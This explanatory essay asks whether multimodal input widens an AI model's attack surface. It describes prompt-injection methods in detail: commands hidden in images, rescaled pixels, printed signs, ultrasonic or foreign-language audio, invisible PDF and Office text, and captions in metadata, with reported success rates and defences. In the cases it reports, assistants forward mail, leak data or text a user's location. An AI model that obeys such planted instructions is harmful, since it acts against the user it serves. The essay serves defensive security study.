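# Does greater multimodal capability widen a model's attack surface?

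## What an attack surface is and how a multimodal model takes in files

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Most large commercial chatbots now run on such models, and people give them invoices, screenshots, contracts and recorded meetings. Any of these files may come from a stranger, who can write instructions into it for the model to read or corrupt it so that the software opening it breaks. Security researchers call the whole set of these openings for attack the attack surface. They disagree about whether reading more kinds of file, or reading them better, makes a model easier to attack, partly because the phrase "attack surface" has never had one settled meaning.

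### Measuring an attack surface

The phrase "attack surface" became popular in software security after 2003, when Michael Howard of Microsoft used it in a magazine article about reducing the parts of a program that outsiders can reach. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 459 of them, or 71%, neither defined it nor cited anyone who had. The others offered 48 definitions between them. The definitions differ enough to change how large a system's attack surface is. If the surface is the set of features on offer, a Windows machine running 50 services has a larger one than a machine running 30. If it consists only of the vulnerabilities an outsider can reach, a program without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, however many file formats it opens.

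The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For AI models, the most useful definition is similar and covers all the points where an outsider can feed input to a system or draw output from it.

The work that researchers cite most often for a definition is *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), in which Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing turned the metaphor into a measurement. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, had already set out the main idea. An attacker has to send data into a system or get data out of it. An entry point is a method, meaning a callable piece of the program's code, through which data comes in from outside, and an exit point is a method through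 which data leaves. To reach these methods the attacker connects over channels such as network sockets, or leaves data in a file or database record that the program will read later. Methods, channels and data are thus the three kinds of resource that an attacker can use. (In work on AI models "channel" has a broader sense: one route by which content reaches the model, such as typed text, an image, a recording or a file's metadata.)

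Not every resource counts equally. Each one contributes the ratio of the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort of getting to it:

contribution of a resource = damage potential ÷ effort

For a method, the analyst estimates damage from the privileges the code runs with, and effort from the access rights a caller needs. For example, the analyst might score administrator privileges as 5, access without a login as 1 and access with an administrator's login as 4. A method that runs with administrator privileges and needs no login then contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5. If the same method requires an administrator's login, it contributes 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The analyst adds up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data, which gives three totals. If one system has a larger total than another for channels but a smaller one for methods, the metric does not rank the two overall.

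The 2007 team tried the metric on two open-source mail servers and two file-transfer servers. To validate it, they surveyed expert users about the choices built into it. They also analyzed Microsoft's security bulletins, which are public notices of flaws, to see whether the features used to estimate damage and effort correlated with the severity of real vulnerabilities. The 2011 paper added a check on patches. If the metric tracks risk, fixing a vulnerability should tend to lower the measurement, and it did for most of the patches examined in the Firefox browser and the ProFTPD file server. These studies support the components of the metric but do not establish that a system with larger totals suffers more break-ins.

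*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that an attack surface does not necessarily depend on vulnerabilities, and that shrinking it does not necessarily improve security. Uninstalling a security program, for example, removes some entry points but leaves the machine less secure. Some researchers have proposed counting only the part of the surface that attackers have used. That works for studying past incidents, but attackers may later use a part that nobody has attacked before, such as a newly added file format.

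### The path of one file

Suppose a clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's invoice, which has arrived as a PDF. The assistant can also search the clerk's mailbox and send replies. An attacker can target either the conventional code that handles the file's bytes or the model's behaviour. A programming mistake in the code may let a malformed file crash the program or make it run code of the attacker's choosing. The model's behaviour is a target even when all the code works as intended, because the attacker only has to get the model to do something its user did not want. Developers can repair a programming mistake by correcting the faulty lines, but there are no such lines to correct when a model obeys the wrong person.

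The system first has to get the file. Two guides for software developers, OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *PDF support*, describe the same three ways: the developer sends the bytes with the request, refers to a file uploaded earlier, or gives a web address to download it from. Conventional code does the downloading. If an outsider can choose the address, code that doesn't check it properly may connect to internal machines that the outsider could not reach directly.

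The system next decodes the file. A parser is code that turns a file's raw bytes into structured data, and a decoder is a parser for a media format, which turns a compressed file into pixels or sound samples. One PDF can require several parsers and decoders, since it may contain fonts and compressed images as well as text. These are the most exposed part of the system's conventional code because they are the first to process bytes that an attacker may have chosen individually, and researchers have found serious flaws in them.

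For a PDF, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems then extract the text of every page, make an image of the page, and give the model both. The text and image can differ because the text stored in a PDF and the marks it displays can come from different parts of the file. Security researchers call it a parser differential when two readers interpret the same input differently. Here the clerk, who looks at the displayed page, may be one reader and the model the other.

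Some systems also use separate tools to extract information from files. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text in an image, a speech recogniser transcribes a recording, and other code may pull out metadata such as a document's author and title. These tools are conventional programs, often with a small model inside, so both kinds of attack can apply to them. An attacker can reach the main model through metadata only if the developer passes it on. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives no metadata from images. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's system parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model, so text in a cell may influence that summary before the main model reads anything.

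The picture of the page now goes to the encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors, the lists of numbers on which the language model works. OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives the arithmetic for models that cut an image into square patches 32 pixels wide. An image needs

patches = ⌈width ÷ 32⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 32⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. An image of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels needs 57 × 75 = 4,275 patches. If the model's limit is 1,536, the system shrinks the image to 1,056 by 1,408 pixels, which needs 33 × 44 = 1,452. The model thus works from a smaller copy than the one the clerk opened, and small print may not survive the change. Recordings go through a comparable process, with short stretches of sound in place of patches.

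*SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of multimodal models, describes the next step as projection into a shared space, in which an image and the words for it get related vectors. From here on, attackers mainly target the model's behaviour. They can shift the vectors by changing pixels in ways that a person looking at the page doesn't notice. The encoder and the language model run on ordinary software, which has its own bugs, but there is less room for malformed input because the attacker's bytes have already become a regular grid of numbers.

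The language model receives its input as one sequence containing the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the text of the invoice and the vectors for its pages. Nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat the clerk's words as orders and the invoice's words as material to summarise. When it does, that is a result of its training.

Finally, the model may call a tool. It writes a command to search the mailbox or send a reply, and conventional code carries it out. A tool can have programming mistakes, but it can also do harm while working correctly, by sending the wrong message to the wrong person. Sun and colleagues class 42 of the attacks they reviewed as attacks on the model and 31 as attacks on the system around it. They stress that a serious breach can happen even when each component behaves safely on its own.

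### Models that see and models that read a transcript

A text-only model can also work with images if OCR software first converts them to text. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, does this for PDFs. When the chosen model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter removes the pictures and forwards only the parsed text. A model that takes images natively receives them as vectors and can use layout, colour and objects that a transcript doesn't record.

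An attacker who writes a sentence on an invoice can reach both a model with native vision and a text-only model fed by OCR. OCR turns the sentence into plain text, which a filter can inspect before the model receives it, but with native vision the sentence may never exist as text outside the model unless the defender runs OCR separately. An attacker can also adjust pixels to target the native model's encoder, whereas adjusted pixels affect the text-only model only if they change what the OCR software reads. However, the text-only setup still needs an image decoder, and it adds the OCR program to the code that an attacker can try to break. Native vision therefore adds several openings compared with a model that never receives files, but it exchanges some openings for others compared with a model fed by OCR.

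Which channels are open depends on how the provider processes files as well as on the model's abilities. In Anthropic's chat application, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*. OpenAI extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files and drops the embedded images. It advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first, which opens a visual channel without changing the model's abilities.

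### The attacks and how researchers score them

Prompt injection is an attack that uses a planted instruction to divert a model from its user's task. A planted instruction is a command that an attacker has put into content the model will read. For example, a clerk asks an assistant to summarize an invoice, but the invoice contains a command to forward the clerk's recent mail to an outside address. The assistant forwards the mail, although the clerk has done nothing unusual. Sun and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection when the command is in outside material such as an email or a web page.

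In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for forging a prescription might ask again for them as a scene in a play, and get them. The same image of text could be used in either attack, but the defences differ because in a jailbreak the model has to resist the person it is supposed to help.

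The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its stated goal. If researchers plant an instruction in 200 invoices and the assistant obeys it in 30, the rate is 15%. Whether they count attempts or cases matters a great deal. An attack may work on only 2% of attempts, but if attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%, of succeeding at least once. The stated goal also matters, because getting a model to mention a planted sentence is far easier than getting it to send mail.

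In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against a particular model or defence until it works or the budget runs out. For example, if a filter blocks every invoice containing the words "forward this email", the attacker tries other wordings until one gets through. Tests that use a fixed collection of old attacks don't include this kind of revision, so a low attack success rate in those tests is weak evidence of safety.

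### Three meanings of "wider"

Sun and colleagues write that combining kinds of data and aligning them in one space "significantly increase the attack surface". This could mean that there are more entry points, that attacks succeed more often at each one, or that each success does more harm, for instance because the assistant can now send mail as well as write summaries. Manadhata and Wing's metric covers the number of entry points directly and the harm through its estimate of damage. It doesn't capture the success rate well, because it measures effort by the access rights an attacker needs, and anyone can send an invoice regardless of how often the model follows the instructions in it.

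The three can change independently. Suppose planted instructions succeed 20% of the time as text and 5% of the time as images. Accepting images adds an entry point, but an attacker who can already plant text and makes only one attempt gains nothing by switching to images. An attacker who can only put up a poster in front of a camera goes from no chance of success to a 5% chance. If the developer then installs a filter that cuts the success rate for text to 1%, images become the best route for every attacker. Neither the number of channels nor the average success rate would show all these differences.

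A model can have an input channel without reading it well. It may accept images but misread small print, or the operator may choose a setting that makes the print illegible. At OpenAI's lowest detail setting, for example, the model receives a version of the image that is only 512 by 512 pixels. The image channel is open in both cases, but the model is unlikely to follow a written instruction it cannot read.

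Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tested how far a model's ability to read can be separated from the rest of its vision. They took photographs containing signs and labels, made copies with the text painted out, and ran both through five small open models. They compared the models' internal activations on the two versions to find what changes when text is present, then removed the main directions of that change while the models ran. In Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy at reading text fell by as much as 69.6 percentage points. Under a closely related setting, the same model's object-counting score rose from 91.4% to 95.7%, and its spatial reasoning score fell only from 81.5% to 79.5%.

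The same treatment impaired InternVL3.5-4B much more. This model takes in all its visual information at the first layer, and its spatial reasoning fell from 69.2% to 25.0%. Reading is therefore fairly separate from other visual skills in some models and closely tied to them in others. The experiments tested reading and other visual tasks, but not whether a model that reads worse also obeys planted text less often.

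## The case that every added channel widens the attack surface

If a text-only assistant is extended to accept pictures and recordings, attackers can try those too, and the text channel stays as open as before. On this view, each added channel widens the attack surface and usually raises attackers' overall chance of success, since they need only one channel to work.

Sun and colleagues go further, arguing that the risk comes from combining kinds of data as well as from accepting them. Images and sounds vary continuously, unlike the discrete symbols of text, so attackers can make changes too small for a person to notice. Aligning images with text then carries these changes into the space the two share. The team concluded that attacks crossing from one kind of data to another "can often be executed more subtly and effectively". They also found that many defences protect only one kind of data.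 In their tests of 15 defences, those built into the model reached at most 51.8% accuracy on altered inputs when an attack combined kinds of data. Filters placed around the model looked more promising.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, writes in *Securing Agentic AI* that the shift to multimodal models and to agents, which act through tools, "is rapidly expanding the attack surface". Conventional software also widens the attack surface, because each new format needs a decoder. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, has warned that AI features make phones decode media before anyone opens the message.

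### The counting argument

The view has a simple mathematical core. Let p₁ be the chance that an attack through the first channel succeeds, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. An attacker who may try every channel once fails only if all n attempts fail. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chances of failure multiply, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

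In an invented example, planted instructions succeed against an assistant 10% of the time as text, 6% as images, 4% as sound and 2% as metadata. Adding images to text raises the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1 − 0.90 × 0.94 = 15.4%. Adding sound raises it to 18.8%, and adding metadata raises it to 20.4%. The chance roughly doubles, even though attacks through each added channel succeed less often than attacks through text.

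If attacks through different channels succeed independently, and adding a channel doesn't change the success rates of the old ones, then a new channel with success chance p raises the attacker's overall chance of success, P, by p × (1 − P). This increase is zero if the new channel never works or the attacker was already certain to succeed, and positive otherwise. Under these assumptions, no added channel can make the system safer.

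The formula also shows why a defence on one channel can help less when an assistant has others. Suppose a text filter cuts the success rate for text attacks from 10% to 1%. The attacker's overall chance of success falls to 1% on a text-only assistant, but only from 20.4% to 12.4% on the assistant with four channels, because the filter doesn't protect the other three.

The doubtful assumption is that attacks through different channels succeed independently. Suppose researchers test 1,000 invoices, and planted text works on 100 of them and planted images on 60. Under independence, both would work on 6 invoices, so an attacker who tried both would succeed on 100 + 60 − 6 = 154. If both work on 40 invoices, the total is 120. If images work only on invoices where text also works, the total is 100, and the image channel adds nothing for this attacker. If the two never work on the same invoice,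 the total is 160.

Attacks through different channels may well succeed in many of the same cases, because the same model decides whether to follow a command however it arrives. A model trained to ignore orders in documents may ignore them in every format. But a filter that inspects only text reduces this overlap, since it blocks text attacks while image attacks still work in the same cases. Researchers therefore need to measure the overlap for each system, which they can't do by multiplying published success rates from separate studies.

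Part of the argument holds even if the channels overlap completely, because the formula applies to an attacker who can use every channel. For an attacker who can only put up a poster, the image channel is the whole attack surface, however well text would have worked.

### Words, puzzles and altered pixels in pictures

The simplest way to hide an instruction in a picture is to write it as readable text. NVIDIA gives the example of a photograph of someone wearing a T-shirt printed with a line of code, which a model took as a request to write the program. Such text is in plain view, but people miss it because they see a person in a shirt, or because they gave the picture to an assistant to avoid reading it themselves.

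Attackers can make the text harder to see by printing it very small or in a colour close to the background. A faint difference in colour still changes the numbers that reach the encoder, so a model may be able to read words that a person overlooks, though this doesn't mean that leading models will obey them.

The red team also gave models instructions using only pictures. Shown a printer, a person waving and a globe in a row, the models interpreted the sequence as "print hello world" and produced the code. A cat next to a document stood for `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a picture of a trash can led to a command that deletes one. A filter that runs OCR on the image and searches the result for suspicious phrases finds nothing, because the pictures contain no letters. These demonstrations came without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but don't provide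 a value of p for the formula.

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues, was an early demonstration that an image could act as an instruction even when it contained nothing to read. The researchers used optimisation to find small changes to images and sounds that steered a model towards an output the attacker chose. The altered pictures still looked like the originals to a person. The attack worked on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, but computing the changes required access to the models' internals, which limits who can use the method against a closed commercial model.

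Many systems shrink large images before the model sees them, and an attacker can hide commands that appear only in the smaller copy. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). It worked on several Google products, including Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and the web version of Gemini, and on Genspark, another company's AI product. On Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and some other systems, the firm extracted users' data.

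Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, which many Claude models receive at 1,456 by 819. Each pixel of the small copy replaces about seven pixels of the original. The software that shrinks the image computes each new pixel as a weighted average of original pixels, and some have much larger weights than others. An attacker who knows the weights can alter mainly the pixels with the largest ones. The changes are scattered specks in a busy picture at full size, but they make up most of the small copy.

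The idea is not new, as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out, but Trail of Bits made it work on current AI products. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the attack, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extends it to other processing steps, such as audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Any step that changes a file after the user has looked at it could in principle create a message the user never saw.

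Better vision can close this opening. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept larger images, so they receive an ordinary screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at full size, while older models get a reduced copy. Very large images are still shrunk for the newer models, but developers can have Anthropic's system reject an oversized image instead of resizing it. The image channel is equally open in all these cases, but an attacker has a second version of the picture to work with only when the system resizes it.

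### Signs in front of a camera

A camera lets people attack a model without access to the user's files or messages. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who cannot query the system, does not know what the user will ask, and can only leave printed text where a camera will see it. They put the text on everyday objects such as paper bags, books and posters. They generated many candidate commands and used an open model to find which were easiest to read in a scene. They then decided where to place the text by using another vision model to estimate which parts of the scene draw the most attention.

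They tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor spaces. The models answered questions about what they saw, planned tasks or gave directions. The attack's success rate ranged from 16% to 98%, and exceeded 70% in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, simulator and task. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounted for six of the other 13. They then had six of the models navigate a small vehicle with a camera, where the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time.

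The rates depended heavily on how visible the sign was to the camera. GPT-4o followed the sign 93% of the time when it was one metre from the vehicle, 82% at three metres and 36% at five metres, the highest rate of the six models at that last distance. In the street simulator, shrinking the object from 13% to 3% of the image cut GPT-4o's rate from 92% to 8% and left the other five models tested at 4% or less. Turning the text by 45 degrees also lowered the rates considerably, although people could still read it easily.

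In a small preliminary test, the team told four chatbots that their name was Nova and showed them images containing a command. All four followed a command addressed to Nova, two followed one addressed to nobody, and none followed one addressed to "Bob". So the attacker may need to know something about the target, even if it is only the product's name.

These numbers are high, but Ling and colleagues used a lenient criterion, counting an attack as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the response. A model that reported a sign telling it to say "stop" but went on with its task would count as hijacked. The criterion is more convincing for the vehicle, since "stop" was one of the driving commands the model could issue. The ten models also date from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

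The study's test of defences supports the view that a channel is hard to close once added. Covering all the text in an image before the model saw it gave the strongest protection, but it also hid the signs that a navigation assistant needs to read. Covering only text with suspicious keywords kept the assistant more useful but stopped fewer attacks.

### Speech mixed into other sound

Microphones are more exposed than cameras in that they pick up sound from all directions. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stranger's command overlaps with the user's own speech. They wrote 200 pairs of a harmless request and a malicious one, covering eight everyday situations such as controlling a smart home or managing money, and turned them into 2,160 attack recordings.

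The recordings disguised the malicious speech in ten ways, which fall into three groups. Some methods put the speech at frequencies above human hearing. In DolphinAttack, a long-known technique of this kind, imperfections in the microphone bring the speech back into the audible range. Other methods distorted the speech until it resembled background noise. The rest left it clearly audible but made it hard for the user to follow, by speeding it up or using a dialect or foreign language.

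Eleven models received the audio mixtures in a closed test environment with more than 50 simulated tools. A judging model compared each result with the model's behaviour on the clean request, and counted the attack as a success if the response and tool calls followed the attacker's intention. This is a stricter test than checking whether one word appears, though the judging model can make mistakes.

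The average success rate was 49.4%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27.0%. Success varied even more by disguise. DolphinAttack averaged 81.6% and foreign-language commands 72.4%, but whispered commands only 5.8%. The risk from the audio channel therefore depends on which disguises an attacker can manage. A foreign-language recording needs only a loudspeaker, whereas the team used a signal generator, an amplifier and a special speaker for its ultrasonic test with volunteers.

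A loud enough attack also often keeps the models from carrying out the user's own request. They followed the user's instruction correctly 76% of the time on average without interference, and 25% under attack. A user whose assistant ignores a question about the weather may well notice that something is wrong, even if they heard nothing odd.

Liu and colleagues tested what people hear by having 20 volunteers use a Doubao AI smartphone while attacks played nearby. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come, and they made 600 judgements in total. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time and few people noticed them, but people often noticed the distorted sounds. When the speech was in dialect or a foreign language, they tended to notice a voice without understanding the command. In another demonstration on the same phone, an inaudible command made the assistant text the user's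 live location to the attacker.

The volunteers all came from the researchers' own laboratory, and the physical tests covered few devices and rooms. At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker pointing straight at the device to 28% at a right angle. But the attack worked on a commercial phone while its owner was speaking to it, which researchers had generally not tried in earlier attacks on voice assistants.

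The team's defence separates overlapping voices and blocks a second speaker who seems to be giving an instruction. It cut DolphinAttack's success rate from 82% to 34%, and the rates for some other disguises to almost zero. In recordings of an office meeting, it also raised a false alarm on 35% of harmless requests, because meetings have many speakers.

### Hidden layers in documents

Documents are prone to parser differentials because an extractor may collect text from a PDF that never appears on the displayed page. An attacker can hide text by placing it beyond the page's edge, setting it in white or tiny type, or using a drawing mode that leaves no mark. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) used such methods to build a collection of 29,322 PDFs for testing software that detects hidden instructions, which a third of the files contain.

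Thienpreecha and Subramanian's main point is that inspecting a PDF after text extraction misses evidence, because extraction discards the positions, colours and drawing modes. A sentence such as "recommend approval" might be innocent on the page but suspicious outside its margins, and the extracted text looks the same in both cases. PromptGuard, a classifier that looks for injected commands in text, missed many of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure classified 95.9% of files correctly in a balanced test, where each attacked file had a harmless counterpart made from the same document. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that this does not show the detector would work on PDFs in general, since they generated all the files themselves.

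Hidden text in PDFs can also serve as a defence. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that conference organisers plant hidden instructions in submitted papers to counter reviewers who hand their reviewing to a chatbot.

Office documents have more hidden layers than PDFs. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The study found 19 kinds of location that a person doesn't see in the normal view but at least one extractor reads, including hidden rows, slides marked as hidden, speaker notes and image descriptions. Another 12 kinds are visible to a person but missing from the output of at least one extractor. A system can't treat every file with a hidden layer as an attack, because 71% of the real presentations Li sampled contain speaker notes and 7% of the Word documents contain hidden text.

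In October 2026 Li tried five attacks on eight products, ten times each. The files presented false or misleading information that a person viewing the document would not see, but they contained no commands. An attack succeeded if the product adopted the information without noting a discrepancy. Three of the attacks bear directly on the counting argument. One file hid a false claim that a company had a security certification, along with a false vendor approval in an image description. Another put a hidden "un" before the visible word "authorized". The third put a safety limit in the page footer, which some extractors skip.

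| Product | Hidden claim | Hidden "un" | Skipped footer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Successful attacks out of ten, from Li. The last four products are coding agents.*

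The hidden claim succeeded in 65% of all trials and the hidden "un" in 61%. If these were independent, an attacker who tried both on a product chosen at random would succeed 1 − 0.35 × 0.39 = 86% of the time. But the hidden "un" worked only on products that the hidden claim already misled every time, so trying both would still succeed only about 65% of the time. They overlap because both attacks depend on the product reading text that the normal view conceals. The footer attack exploits a different behavior, and it misled Antigravity, which the other two never did. Combining it with the hidden claim would raise the attacker's chance to about 78%. These figures are rough because they come from eight products and a handful of files, but they show how much assuming independence can overstate the gain from a new hiding place.

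Li also found that the software mattered more than the model. When GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 received the same misleading extracted text, all three gave the attacker's answer in every trial. ChatGPT ignored the hidden claims, but a spreadsheet cell that displayed $1,000 but stored 1,000,000 misled it every time.

One of Li's results is evidence against the counting argument. The document application Notion lets users choose among several models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text alone, and all 50 attacks on each succeeded. Grok-4.6 also used a picture of the displayed document, and none of the 50 attacks on it succeeded. The models differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the recorded steps show that the picture gave Grok the version a person would see. The formula assumes that adding a channel leaves the success rates of attacks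 through the other channels unchanged. Here the added visual channel seems to have lowered them, because the system could check the extracted text against the picture.

### Metadata

A file's metadata, such as the date, location and caption stored with a photograph, is a good place for an attacker to plant an instruction because most people never look at it. *IntraGuard* lists metadata among the places where earlier researchers put commands in PDFs.

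However, the fields reach a model only if software copies them into its context, and Anthropic says that Claude receives none from images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* likewise states that the model doesn't process original file names or metadata. If both descriptions are accurate, a command in a photo's caption field can't work when a user simply attaches the photo, even if the model readily obeys commands elsewhere.

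Other software does copy the fields. ractogateway, a small open-source library, has an image reader that turns a picture's properties into text, including the EXIF tags that cameras write into photographs. The library is a tool for retrieval systems, which search a store of material and add relevant items to the model's context. Coding agents are less predictable because they write their own scripts to inspect files. An agent might print a photo's metadata and read it even if the company's chat product never would.

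These are vendor statements and a piece of source code, not tests of what products do. Li's October 2026 trials come closest to such a test, because the file with the false certification also carried a false claim in an image's description field. Five of the eight products adopted the attacker's account every time, and ChatGPT never did. But the trials don't separate the effect of the description field from that of the hidden text, and a description in a Word file reaches the model by a different route from the tags in a photograph.

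Metadata in a retrieval system can do harm even if it contains no commands. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes captions for stored images. Each caption must sound factual, seem relevant to the image and a likely question, and give a plausible wrong answer. When a user asks that question, the system may retrieve the image and pass its caption to the model as evidence. The user sees an ordinary photograph and an answer that appears to come from it.

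## The case that added channels matter less than training and permissions

An attacker who wants to mislead the clerk's assistant can already send an email. On the opposing view, letting the assistant also accept pictures and recordings adds little to the danger, which depends more on how well the developer has trained the model to ignore outsiders' commands and on what the developer lets the assistant do. This argument combines points from several groups of researchers, and some of its steps have better support than others.

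### Attackers already have text

In a post about its AI browser, Atlas, OpenAI says an agent may come across planted instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page. It calls this an "effectively unbounded surface area". Nearly all of these can hold plain text, so an attacker rarely needs an image to reach the model.

Attackers already use text in this way. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak files.

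The argument is stronger for an attacker who can keep trying. In the earlier example, 100 independent attempts with a 2% success rate gave an 87% chance of at least one success. If those attempts are emails, adding an image with the same success rate raises that chance by only about 0.3 percentage points (0.02 × 0.13), the same as adding another email. The image channel helps this attacker only if images work better than text, or if they work where text keeps failing, for example because a filter blocks every wording.

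*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test of a second channel. The benchmark's agents normally read a page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the kind screen readers use. When an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash also received a screenshot, attacks succeeded in 11 of 105 trials, compared with 9 of 104 without it. With so few trials, the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

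### Taking away vision leaves the words

A developer could use a text-only model and convert images to text with OCR. This would block attacks that alter pixels to manipulate the image encoder, as well as picture puzzles that contain no text. But OCR would still pass on commands written in an image, as a speech recogniser would pass on spoken ones. To keep those commands out, the assistant would have to stop accepting image and audio files.

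Giving the assistant OCR transcripts instead of images could even make it easier to attack, because the planted words would then arrive as text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed 42% of simple commands in OCR transcripts but only 1% when it saw the same pages as images.

Text extraction also lets in words that a person can't see. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested PDFs whose stored text differs from the displayed page. With one-page files, the attack succeeded in 12 of 25 trials through Gemini's API, which extracted the text. It failed in all 25 trials in the Gemini 3 web chat, which behaved as if it read images of the pages. With 120-page files, it succeeded in 21 of 25 web chat trials. The system may process long files differently because reading page images takes more resources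 as documents get longer. Reading page images was safer for the short files, but users could not choose that method or tell when the system had stopped using it.

### What models learn to obey

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a model might be less likely to obey a command in a picture than one in text, even if it reads the picture perfectly. A language model first learns to predict text, then learns to follow instructions by training on written instructions paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Images enter training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about, and speech as something to transcribe. Zhang and colleagues call this difference in obedience the modality gap, and their defence exploits it by turning untrusted text into pictures.

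The gap depends on how developers currently train models. Training agents to operate a computer by looking at the screen may teach them to act on words in images, and Zhang and colleagues expect such training to shrink the gap.

Developers can also train a model to consider where an instruction comes from, whatever its format. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes such a rule from the 2024 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave. By default, models had to treat instructions in multimodal data, file attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands. A model that always followed this rule would resist planted instructions on every channel, while one that often broke it would be at risk from plain text alone. A new channel would add risk only if the model followed the rule less reliably there.

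A model that receives both a document's text and a picture of its pages can also compare the two. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge. The PDF's invisible text contained a sixth problem and several instructions for AI systems, including a request to identify themselves and one involving a cryptographic signature. Both assistants pointed out that the sixth problem was not on the printed page but solved it anyway. Neither carried out the signing request or visibly identified itself.

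Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant and did not control how the assistants processed the PDF. But the result shows that an assistant can notice hidden content and still let it change the task. The extra algebra was harmless, and a teacher reading the answers would have learned about it. Noticing hidden content would be much less useful if the assistant did so only after sending an email.

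### Limiting what a successful attack can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Each new channel adds sources, while the assistant's permissions determine its sinks.

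A rough calculation shows why permissions may matter more. The expected loss from an attack is its chance of success multiplied by the damage it does. In the earlier invented example, adding images to text raised the chance from 10% to 15.4%, which makes the expected loss about 1.5 times as large. If a misleading summary costs the clerk's company $50 and a leaked contract costs $50,000, letting the assistant send mail could make the expected loss 1,000 times as large. Because chance and damage multiply, a new channel also adds the most expected loss when the assistant has powerful tools.

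OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it uses separate software to limit refunds. OpenAI argues that filters alone can't protect an agent because the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request.

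If some attacks will succeed anyway, developers can start by switching off channels that the assistant doesn't need. An invoice assistant can refuse recordings without becoming less useful, and doing so keeps malformed files away from the audio decoder. The system has to refuse the file before opening it, because otherwise a speech recogniser may still pass the words to the model.

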